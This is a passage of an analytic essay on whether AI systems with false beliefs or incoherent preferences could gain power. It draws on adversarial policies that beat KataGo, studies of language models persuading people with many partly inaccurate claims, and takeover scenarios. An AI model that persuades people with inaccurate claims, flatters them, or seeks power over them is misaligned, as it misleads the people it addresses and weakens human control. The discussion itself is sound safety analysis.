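Sohl-Dickstein is right that incoherence offers little protection against accidental harm. It might offer more protection against a system that needs to carry out a long plan. But people are as inconsistent as he says, and they still carried out the long plans needed to build drains and bleach factories. To complete a project, people need to be consistent about that project, but they can be inconsistent about other things. An engineer who keeps quitting smoking and starting again can still design a bridge, as long as she doesn't keep changing her mind about the design.

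Defenders of the older picture also reply that very incoherent systems are unlikely to become powerful in the first place. Developers train systems to complete useful work, and customers pay for systems that can do it, so training and competition favour coherence as well as intelligence. An AI too erratic to take over the world would probably also lose business to a more reliable one. AI companies are already trying to build systems that can complete longer tasks, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures how long a task these systems can complete.

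This is a good reason to expect commercial AI systems to become more consistent at their work. But it has the same limit as Bales's version of the argument from exploitation, because customers reward only the consistency they can notice. A company that buys an AI to do its accounts will complain if the same records produce different totals on different days, but it won't find out whether the AI has circular preferences about matters that never come up in accounting.

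## False beliefs and limited understanding

A false belief makes a system less effective only if it changes what the system does. A company will soon notice if its accounting AI gets the sums wrong, but if the sums are right, it may never find out that the AI has a false idea of what money is.

### Why a rough picture can be enough

To choose well, a system has to rank the best option first, but it doesn't have to know how good that option is, or why. Suppose a farmer can plant potatoes, barley or oats, which would earn her 100, 60 and 20. She believes that a river god adds 1,000 to the value of every harvest, so she expects 1,100, 1,060 and 1,020. Her estimates are all far too high, but she still plants potatoes, as she would with perfect knowledge.

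Belief in the god does no harm because he is supposed to be equally generous to every crop. Errors that differ between options can change how the system ranks them, but the resulting loss of value is limited. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of an option $a$ and $\hat V(a)$ the system's estimate of it, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than $e$. The system chooses the option $c$ with the highest estimate, while the best option is $b$.

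1. The estimate for $c$ is at most $e$ too high, so $V(c)\ge\hat V(c)-e$.
2. The system chose $c$ because no other option had a higher estimate, so $\hat V(c)\ge\hat V(b)$.
3. The estimate for $b$ is at most $e$ too low, so $\hat V(b)\ge V(b)-e$.

Putting these together gives

$$V(c)\ge V(b)-2e.$$

The chosen option is therefore at most $2e$ worse than the best one. If the best option is more than $2e$ better than every other option, the system is certain to choose it.

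Suppose the farmer stops believing in the river god, but her estimates can still be wrong by up to 15 in either direction.

| Crop | True value | Lowest possible estimate | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 100 | 85 | 115 |
| Barley | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| Oats | 20 | 5 | 35 |

Even if she underestimates potatoes and overestimates barley by the full 15, she compares 85 with 75 and plants potatoes, because their lead of 40 is more than twice 15. If her errors could reach 25, she might put potatoes at 75 and barley at 85, plant barley and lose 40, which is still within the limit of 50.

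The bound depends on the largest error, not the typical one. A farmer who values a thousand crops almost perfectly but wrongly thinks nettles sell for 500 will plant nettles. Considering more options can make this worse, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the biggest overestimates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

### Competence without comprehension

A system can also act effectively with little understanding of what it is doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension" and credited Alan Turing and Charles Darwin with showing it was possible. Turing showed that a machine could do calculations, then the job of human "computers", by following simple rules and without knowing what a number is. Darwin showed that natural selection could produce wings and eyes without understanding anything.

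In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett compares a termite mound with a church it closely resembles, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and reasons for his decisions, but no termite has a plan of the mound or is in charge.

A system can succeed at a task without a designer who fully understands that task. A pocket calculator works because its engineers understood arithmetic, but nobody designed termites, and programs that learn depend only partly on their designers' understanding. The engineers who build a program to play the board game Go do not have to know how to judge a difficult position, because the program can learn this by playing against itself.

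Dennett thought comprehension was useful, that it came in degrees, and that minds build it out of simpler competences. Gaudí could have predicted what would happen if he made a tower twice as tall, whereas termites can't predict the result before they start building.

Having no beliefs about something is different from having false ones. A calculator, for example, has no theory of arithmetic that could mislead it. Alvin Plantinga argues that evolution would not necessarily give creatures true beliefs, even though creatures that act on their beliefs seem to need true ones.

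### Plantinga's tiger

Plantinga (2000) argues in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* that anyone who believes evolution was blind should doubt the reliability of their own mind. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive and reproduce. Beliefs affect survival only through behaviour, and many combinations of beliefs and desires produce the same behaviour.

In an earlier book, Plantinga imagined a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger and must run away to survive. Paul might run because he believes that tigers are dangerous and wants to live. But he would also run, and survive, if he thought the tiger was a large, friendly cat, wanted to stroke it, and believed that the best way to stroke a tiger was to run away from it.

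Plantinga uses this against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. If evolution without God gives us no reason to expect true beliefs, then someone who accepts both evolution and naturalism has a reason to doubt all of their beliefs, including those two. The argument concludes that nobody can rationally believe both once they have thought about the matter. It does not conclude that naturalism is false, as Cross points out in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*.

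*Superintelligence 9*, an online reading-group post about Bostrom's book, quotes a passage in which Danaher applies the argument to machine intelligence. He describes evolution as a process that finds means to an end, which is the survival of genes. If such a process can produce useful false beliefs, a machine that is very good at achieving its goals may have them too. Danaher adds that people will guide the early development of AI and will presumably try to give it true beliefs. But Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that high intelligence may not bring true beliefs in every area we care about, and Danaher considers this harder to refute.

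False beliefs can be useful. Suppose that one in every hundred long, thin objects in the grass is a snake, and that a bite does an animal 1,000 times as much harm as jumping away. An animal that takes all hundred objects for snakes is wrong 99 times, but its hundred jumps do it only a tenth as much harm as the bite they prevent. An animal that could tell snakes from sticks would do better still, since it would jump only once.

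Paul's false beliefs are less useful than they look. If he thinks that running away is the way to stroke an animal, he will run from dogs he wants to stroke. If he thinks this only about tigers, he will still make mistakes when he finds a dead tiger with a valuable skin, or when his child wants to stroke a live one. For each new situation, he needs another false belief to cancel out the effects of the old ones. The belief that tigers eat people would lead him to act well in all these cases. A brain that can form true beliefs about animals is therefore probably more useful than one that relies on false beliefs that happen to help.

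*What, however, is the EAAN?* (2012), a blog post on Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism (EAAN), also accepts that evolution can give animals reliable beliefs about everyday matters such as an approaching tiger. Blondé (2023), in *EVAAN*, defends a more cautious version that applies only to metaphysical beliefs.

The narrower argument is more plausible and also seems to fit machines better. Developers can test whether an AI's code runs or its weather forecast comes true, and train it to do better, but they have no such test for its beliefs about consciousness or the purpose of life. Where they rely on people's approval instead, they may reward flattery. So a machine could have accurate beliefs about everything that affects its performance and still have strange beliefs about other things.

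### When circumstances change

Cholera spreads when people swallow bacteria, usually in dirty water, but in the middle of the nineteenth century most London officials believed that foul air caused it. Their theory still led to some useful measures, because sewage both smells and carries the bacteria. From 1859 Joseph Bazalgette built a huge sewer system, partly to get rid of the smell. It carried sewage away from the part of the Thames that supplied drinking water, and epidemic cholera disappeared from the districts it served.

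A decade earlier, the same theory had led Edwin Chadwick and his fellow commissioners to make things worse. They ordered workers to flush stinking sewers into the Thames, which removed the smell from the streets but put the sewage into the drinking water. They did this during the epidemic of 1848 and 1849, which killed about 14,000 Londoners.

The theory that bad smells cause disease worked only when removing the smell also removed the bacteria. Many useful false beliefs similarly depend on two things occurring together, and people can't use the belief to predict when they won't. A sailor with the wrong theory of the stars can still navigate by them on Earth, but the theory would be unreliable for navigating to Mars.

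Chadwick's failure was accidental. An intelligent opponent can look for the circumstances in which someone's beliefs fail, and then bring those circumstances about.

### The Go programs that lost to a bad player

Researchers did this to KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player can capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely, unless the group has enough secure empty space inside it to survive.

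In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It could test how KataGo would respond to any position but had no access to KataGo's internal settings. Their first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The attack failed completely once KataGo was forbidden to pass early, so the researchers trained another attacker against the repaired version.

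The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a superhuman version of KataGo that searched about 4,000 steps before each move. When KataGo searched ten million steps, which could take more than an hour a move on an expensive home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker played Go so badly that even amateurs could beat it. Before the attacker captured the ring, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the games and then won more than 90% of his games against a leading KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

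KataGo's estimates were excellent in ordinary games, so its average error was small. But the attacker steered towards the positions where the error was largest, and the $2e$ bound depends on the error in those positions. If KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning a game that it is about to lose, $e$ is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing.

KataGo's developer then added positions with rings to its training, and the original attacker won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against that version when KataGo searched about 4,000 steps before each move.

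Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined later versions of KataGo, whose developer had added more ring positions to the training by hand. They also trained KataGo over nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to resist. Finally, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence.

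| Program | Best attacker's win rate with 65,536 search steps a move |
|---|---|
| KataGo with hand-made ring positions, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them all. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. But one new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as KataGo, beat it 81% of the time when KataGo searched 512 steps. The same attacker won just 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, so searching further did help against some attacks.

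Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings. Human players saw only slight differences between the rings and could easily deal with them all, but training KataGo against one kind did not prepare it well for another. Tseng and colleagues had also found a quite different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then needed to capture one back, but couldn't because the rules forbade repeating an earlier board position. These programs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to beat.

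KataGo is strong despite this mistake. Professionals and enthusiasts used it for about three years after its release in 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the mistake in that time. A system with a serious false belief can win for years if its opponents play normally, but it can start losing as soon as one of them discovers the mistake, especially if the trick is easy to teach.

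### Clever people with false beliefs

KataGo's understanding is patchy, which may seem unsurprising because it is good at only one thing. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has found that people with high general intelligence can also have patchy judgement. He uses the word "dysrationalia" for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence.

In 2008, Stanovich and Richard West published experiments comparing American university students' scores on the SAT, a college entrance test that correlates strongly with intelligence, with their performance on problems designed to reveal biases. Students with higher scores were about as likely as the others to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate, or to let money already spent influence a decision. They were also about as prone to myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. For example,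 American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American car, and this difference was no smaller among students with higher scores.

Intelligence did help with other problems, such as judging whether an argument was logically valid when its conclusion was hard to believe. Stanovich and West suggest that it helps most when people realise their first answer may be wrong and have the knowledge to correct it. An intelligent person who never suspects she is being unfair has no reason to correct herself, and may use her intelligence to find better excuses.

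Intelligence and rationality do seem to be related. When Stanovich and his colleagues later built a long test covering many kinds of rational thinking, total scores correlated fairly strongly with intelligence. The earlier experiments may have understated the relationship because they tested university students, and correlations tend to look weaker in a group whose members are similar. But the earlier results still make it unsafe to assume that general ability will correct every bias.

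Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to copy DNA, and he also denied that HIV causes AIDS. His denial did not stop his method from working, and the prize probably helped his view of AIDS reach more people.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments on AI persuasion so far suggest that a machine doesn't need the truth to persuade people any more than it does to play Go. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

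Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims the models made. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's position. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was among the most persuasive, moving them almost 12 points. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

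Tailoring the arguments to each participant added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade them by exploiting personal information. Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Telling stories, appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their own experiences all worked less well.

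Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Other changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate too.

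| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies from open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | No clear effect | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to make up information | No clear effect | −2.5 |

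Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

The models persuaded people by making a lot of claims, and when they made more claims, more of them were false. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. These results therefore don't show that falsehoods are more persuasive than truths.

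Influence and accuracy can increase together. In one study, researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, and the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The experiments also measured what the models wrote, not what they believed, if they believe anything. A model may write something false even though it would answer a direct question correctly. But this makes little difference to the reader. If readers do not penalise false statements, a persuader who believes them will do as well as one who is lying.

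### Whether listeners notice

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. The 6,923 participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who normally approach the public, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

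| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place. They became slightly more persuasive, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

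Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to about the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say.

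Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

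Some of the models in this study were more accurate than the humans, and others were much less accurate. So developers can make a persuasive AI accurate, but it hardly needs to be accurate to persuade its audience.

The last experiment also found effects on donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p.

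Much of this influence was short-lived. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to chat for pay, and voters outside a study may leave the conversation. To have lasting power over public opinion, a system would probably have to reach people repeatedly.

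### Which kinds of power tolerate false beliefs

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that crops could pass on characteristics they had acquired during their lives. His theory was false and did not improve wheat crops, but it helped his career a great deal, as he was good at telling Stalin what Stalin wanted to hear. In 1948 the government made Lysenko's theory the official one, and biologists who disagreed lost their jobs.

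A person or AI system can influence people despite having false beliefs about almost any subject except those people. Lysenko was influential despite being wrong about inheritance, but he needed to understand Stalin. A language model can win an argument about housing with invented figures if it has learned what sort of figures people find convincing, though this will work less well on an audience that checks them.

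A system can win a narrow contest despite false beliefs about everything outside the contest, and even about some things inside it. KataGo doesn't need information about what a board is made of or who invented the game. Its mistake about rings did not matter until someone looked for it. This kind of power is less secure when an opponent can practise against a copy of the system, as Wang and colleagues did.

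False beliefs are more likely to cause failure in engineering, because persuading people can't keep a bridge up. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software reported thruster force in pounds and another's expected newtons. The spacecraft came too close to Mars and was destroyed. Engineers can still succeed with false beliefs about other things. Bazalgette was wrong about cholera, but he had to get the slope of his sewers right for them to work.

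Long plans multiply the opportunities for error. Suppose that each step depends on a separate belief that has a 99% chance of being true, and that one false belief ruins the plan. The chance of success after $n$ steps is

$$0.99^n,$$

which is about 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100. Real plans are usually more forgiving, because people notice when something goes wrong and correct it. This is harder in new conditions, where nobody knows what a normal result looks like and old rules of thumb may not apply. A plan to take over the world would be long, and many of its steps would be new, so a system with serious false beliefs about how the world works would probably fail at it.

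However, someone with influence over others can rely on their true beliefs. A year after Stalin's government banned genetics, it tested its first atomic bomb. Stalin did not have to understand plutonium, because his physicists did, and spies had brought them the American design.

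## Markets, institutions and natural selection

Stalin could delegate the work on plutonium to people who understood it. Other processes have changed the world at least as much as the atomic bomb did, even though nobody directing them understood the result and sometimes nobody was directing them.

### Natural selection

Living things vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the features that helped their parents. Bacteria reproduce so quickly that this process can make them resistant to an antibiotic in days.

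Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and a copying error has made one in every hundred million resistant to a drug. The drug kills all but ten of them. If the survivors divide once an hour, there are a billion again after 27 hours, nearly all of them resistant. A further copying error in one of these may let it survive a higher dose.

Bacteria can become resistant to a drug without ever meeting it, as Joshua and Esther Lederberg demonstrated in 1952. They grew colonies on a dish without antibiotic, pressed a piece of velvet onto it, and used the velvet to stamp copies of the colonies onto several dishes containing streptomycin. The few survivors appeared at the same spots on each dish, so they must have come from colonies that were already resistant.

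In 2016 Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and their colleagues filmed bacteria evolving antibiotic resistance on a dish more than a metre long, with bands of antibiotic that got stronger towards the middle. The bacteria spread to the edge of each stronger band and stopped until a mutant appeared that could live in it. In less than two weeks, their descendants were growing in about a thousand times the dose that had stopped the original bacteria. Some highly resistant mutants never reached the stronger bands because less resistant neighbours had already filled the space in front of them, whereas a plant breeder would have picked them out and moved them forward.

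One international study estimated that antibiotic resistance caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. But the lack of foresight also gives doctors an advantage. If one bacterium in a hundred million resists drug A, and one in a hundred million independently resists drug B, the expected number that resist both in a population of a billion is

$$10^9\times10^{-8}\times10^{-8}=10^{-7}.$$

A patient who takes both drugs at once will therefore almost certainly have no bacteria that can survive both, whereas taking A first and B later gives the bacteria time to acquire the two mutations in turn. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. A general facing two defences could spend years preparing to break both, but natural selection can only preserve variants that already help.

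### Traders who bid at random

The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder wanted to know how much a market's success depends on what the people in it know. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reviews their 1993 experiment and the research that followed.

Each market had twelve traders. The experimenters told each buyer how much a unit of an unnamed good was worth to them, and each seller how much a unit would cost them. Buyers called out bids and sellers called out offers, and when a bid met an offer the two traded at whichever price had come first. The traders were business students in some markets and computer programs in others. The programs had no memory or strategy and called out random whole numbers between 1 and 200. One kind of program had a "budget constraint", which stopped it from buying for more than the good was worth to it or selling for less than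 its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible.

| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Business students | Close to 99% |
| Random programs with the constraint | Close to 99% |
| Random programs without it | About 90% at most |

A small example shows how random bidding can do so well. Suppose Ann would pay up to 100 for a bicycle, Bob 80 and Cal 40, while Dee would sell hers for 20, Ed for 50 and Fay for 90. The total gains from trade are largest, at 110, if Ann and Bob buy from Dee and Ed. If all six trade, the gains fall to 60.

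With the constraint, Ann bids at random between 0 and 100, and Dee asks for a random price between 20 and 200. Ann's bid exceeds Dee's asking price about 18% of the time, while Cal's does so less than 3% of the time. People with more to gain therefore tend to trade first, even though nobody has worked out who they are.

The example also shows why the result depends on the shape of supply and demand. If Cal would pay up to 70, his bid beats Dee's offer about 10% of the time, close to Bob's 12.5%, so he will often get a bicycle that was worth more to Bob. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder later found that efficiency depends partly on the values and costs of the traders who would not trade in an efficient market.

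The best-known criticism about supply and demand concerns prices, not efficiency. Gode and Sunder reported that prices in the constrained markets moved towards equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that random traders' average prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Cliff (2008) explains that random bids and offers overlap over a range of prices. The average price will be close to equilibrium if that range is symmetrical around it, and otherwise will differ from it by a predictable amount.

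Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that prices converge at all with random traders. In their comparison, prices in a typical trading period varied about five times as much with random traders as with people. They also object to the name "budget constraint". A buyer who values some wheat at 100 may have 500 in her pocket, and an auctioneer cannot know that she ought to stop at 100, so her refusal to pay more is her own judgement rather than a market rule. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly concludes that random traders have more rationality built in than people had believed.

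Gjerstad and Shachat are right about the constraint, which seems to account for most of the difference between the two kinds of random trader. But refusing a loss takes very little judgement, and a program with no other judgement can help produce a nearly ideal distribution of goods if the auction has suitable rules. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, takes the moderate position that some market outcomes are robust and others depend on how intelligent the traders are.

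### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

A group can do better than its members' abilities would suggest, as in Gode and Sunder's markets, but it can also do worse. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit published a general study of the discursive dilemma, a problem that legal scholars had already noticed in courts.

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder. The builder must pay if he had a valid contract (p) and broke it (q). Three judges vote on each question.

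| | p: there was a contract | q: he broke it | p and q: he must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the court holds by majority vote that there was a contract, that the builder broke it, and that these two claims are not both true.

The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the last question, in which case the builder pays nothing. Or it could vote on p and q and draw the conclusion from the results, in which case he pays, even though two of the three judges think he shouldn't. List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. If a voting method accepts any consistent set of opinions from the judges, gives every judge the same influence, and treats every proposition by the same rule, it will sometimes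 produce collective opinions that are inconsistent or incomplete.

Something similar happened in the US Supreme Court in 1991, in *Arizona v. Fulminante*, a murder case that depended on a confession. Only four of the nine justices would have overturned the conviction on their own views of the case. But one majority held that the police informer had coerced the confession, and a different majority held that using it had not been harmless. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the first majority's finding and voted for a new trial, which Fulminante got.

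The court's ruling determines whether the builder in the example has to pay, even if the court's opinions are inconsistent, because bailiffs enforce the ruling and not the reasoning behind it. The inconsistency does more harm later, when a lawyer can't clearly tell from these votes how the court will treat the next builder. If a court were inconsistent often enough, people might take their disputes elsewhere.

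### Knight Capital

People can also give a machine this kind of power. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital accidentally gave it to software that it had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated what went wrong and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

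1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal which had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one.
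4. On 1 August the signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 for each order. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price of each moved by more than 10%. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost over $460 million.

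Knight's systems held enough information to prevent this. Another part of the software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the router. Before the market opened, Knight's staff received 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they did not usually read such messages. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started Power Peg too.

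Power Peg could move share prices without any aim or understanding because Knight had connected it to the exchanges and had to pay for whatever it bought. But it could only waste this power. Like the drunk driver who closes a motorway, it shows how much damage a defective system can do from a position of trust, but it doesn't explain how such a system could gain that position by its own efforts.

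### Corporations and borrowed reason

Companies come closer to winning power for themselves. They can pursue a goal for decades, and some writers have compared them to AI with badly chosen goals. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs". That year another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, argued that the hypothetical AI that wrecks the world to achieve a single goal closely resembles a technology company that pursues growth regardless of the harm.

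Cigarette manufacturers fit the comparison well. In 2006 the US federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the big American tobacco companies had spent about fifty years deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. Few of the farmers, accountants and lorry drivers involved can have wanted customers to get lung cancer. But the companies made money from cigarettes and used some of it to hire scientists and lawyers who helped them sell more.

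The comparison has limits because a company consists of people, some of whom have consciences. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, went on television in 1996 to tell the public what the company knew. Companies also act slowly enough for governments to tax and sue them, and managers often care more about their own jobs than about profit. An AI might have nobody like Wigand inside it and might act much faster. Tobacco companies are good evidence that an organisation can become rich and influential while doing great harm, but we can't predict much about an AI's behaviour from theirs.

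Wigand also illustrates the objection that, in all of these examples except natural selection, the system's reasoning comes from people. The tobacco companies had competent chemists. The three judges were each consistent, Knight's engineers had built a router that worked for years, and even the random traders could not trade at a loss and followed auction rules that people had designed. Perhaps sound judgement gave each of these systems its power, and a lack of it affected only how the system used that power.

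The objection seems right about the source of the power, but it offers little reassurance. The tobacco companies needed people with good judgment about chemistry, advertising and law, but they did not need anyone with both good judgment about whether to sell cigarettes and the authority to stop. The members of a group can reason well about their own tasks without any of them reasoning about the final result. Any machine that can hire people, or persuade them to help it, could use their reasoning in the same way.

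The objection applies even less to natural selection. Doctors and farmers speed up resistance by using antibiotics carelessly, but resistance genes first evolved without any mind contributing to them. In 2011 researchers reported finding such genes in 30,000-year-old frozen soil from the Yukon.

However, natural selection is not a cognitive system in the ordinary sense. It has no beliefs that could be false or preferences that could conflict, so the term "irrational" does not apply to it. It also needs huge numbers of trials, most of which fail. It is excellent evidence that large and intricate effects do not require a reasoner, but much weaker evidence about what a reasoner with bad judgement could achieve.

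### Trust and cooperation

The main argument that following norms brings power starts from the fact that hardly anyone can do much alone. A general needs soldiers and a merchant needs credit, and people tend to withdraw their help from anyone who cheats them. To gain influence among others, a system would therefore have to keep its promises and treat people fairly, whatever its final goal.

Economists study this with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) used a version in which a player earned the following points.

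| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting always pays more. But if the partner responds by defecting from then on, the player gains 2 points once and loses 23 in every later round. Let $\delta$ be the chance that there is another round. Against a partner who responds this way, cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting when

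$$\frac{48}{1-\delta}\ge50+\frac{25\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true whenever $\delta$ is at least 0.08. In the main version of the experiment $\delta$ was 0.75, so cooperation was well worth it with a partner like that. The risk was that the partner might defect from the start.

Proto and colleagues gave university students an intelligence test, split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why, and had the students in each group play against one another. The two kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the cooperation rate was 80 to 90% in the higher-scoring groups but still about 40% in the lower-scoring groups, which also earned less per round.

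When the researchers asked the students whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers, so the difference does not seem to come from better motives. The lower-scoring students were more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but often led the partner to stop cooperating. In another game, where nobody could gain by abandoning a successful arrangement, the two groups cooperated about equally.

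The researchers also sorted some students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated more in the first round, but the difference was small by the end. In this experiment, understanding one's own interests did more to sustain cooperation than agreeableness did.

Intelligence does not always help people cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found more cooperation overall in groups of mixed ability than in groups separated by ability, although the higher-scoring players did worse in the mixed groups. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had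 less trust in less intelligent partners.

These experiments support the claim that cooperation benefits those who cooperate. They give much less support to the claim that a system needs good values to cooperate, since a selfish player who can work out those benefits has the same reason to do it.

### Cooperation while it pays

Cooperation for gain also lasts only as long as the gain does. When Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round from 0.75 to 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session. Cooperating could still have been profitable, but only if more of the other players cooperated. Suppose every other player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects. Cooperating then earns more than defecting if at least 16% of the others are cooperators in the longer games, compared with 38% in the shorter ones.

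A change in power can have a larger effect. Let $a$ be what a player earns when both cooperate, $b$ what it earns by cheating a cooperative partner, and $d$ what it earns once the partner has stopped cooperating. Cooperation is worthwhile only if

$$\delta\ge\frac{b-a}{b-d}.$$

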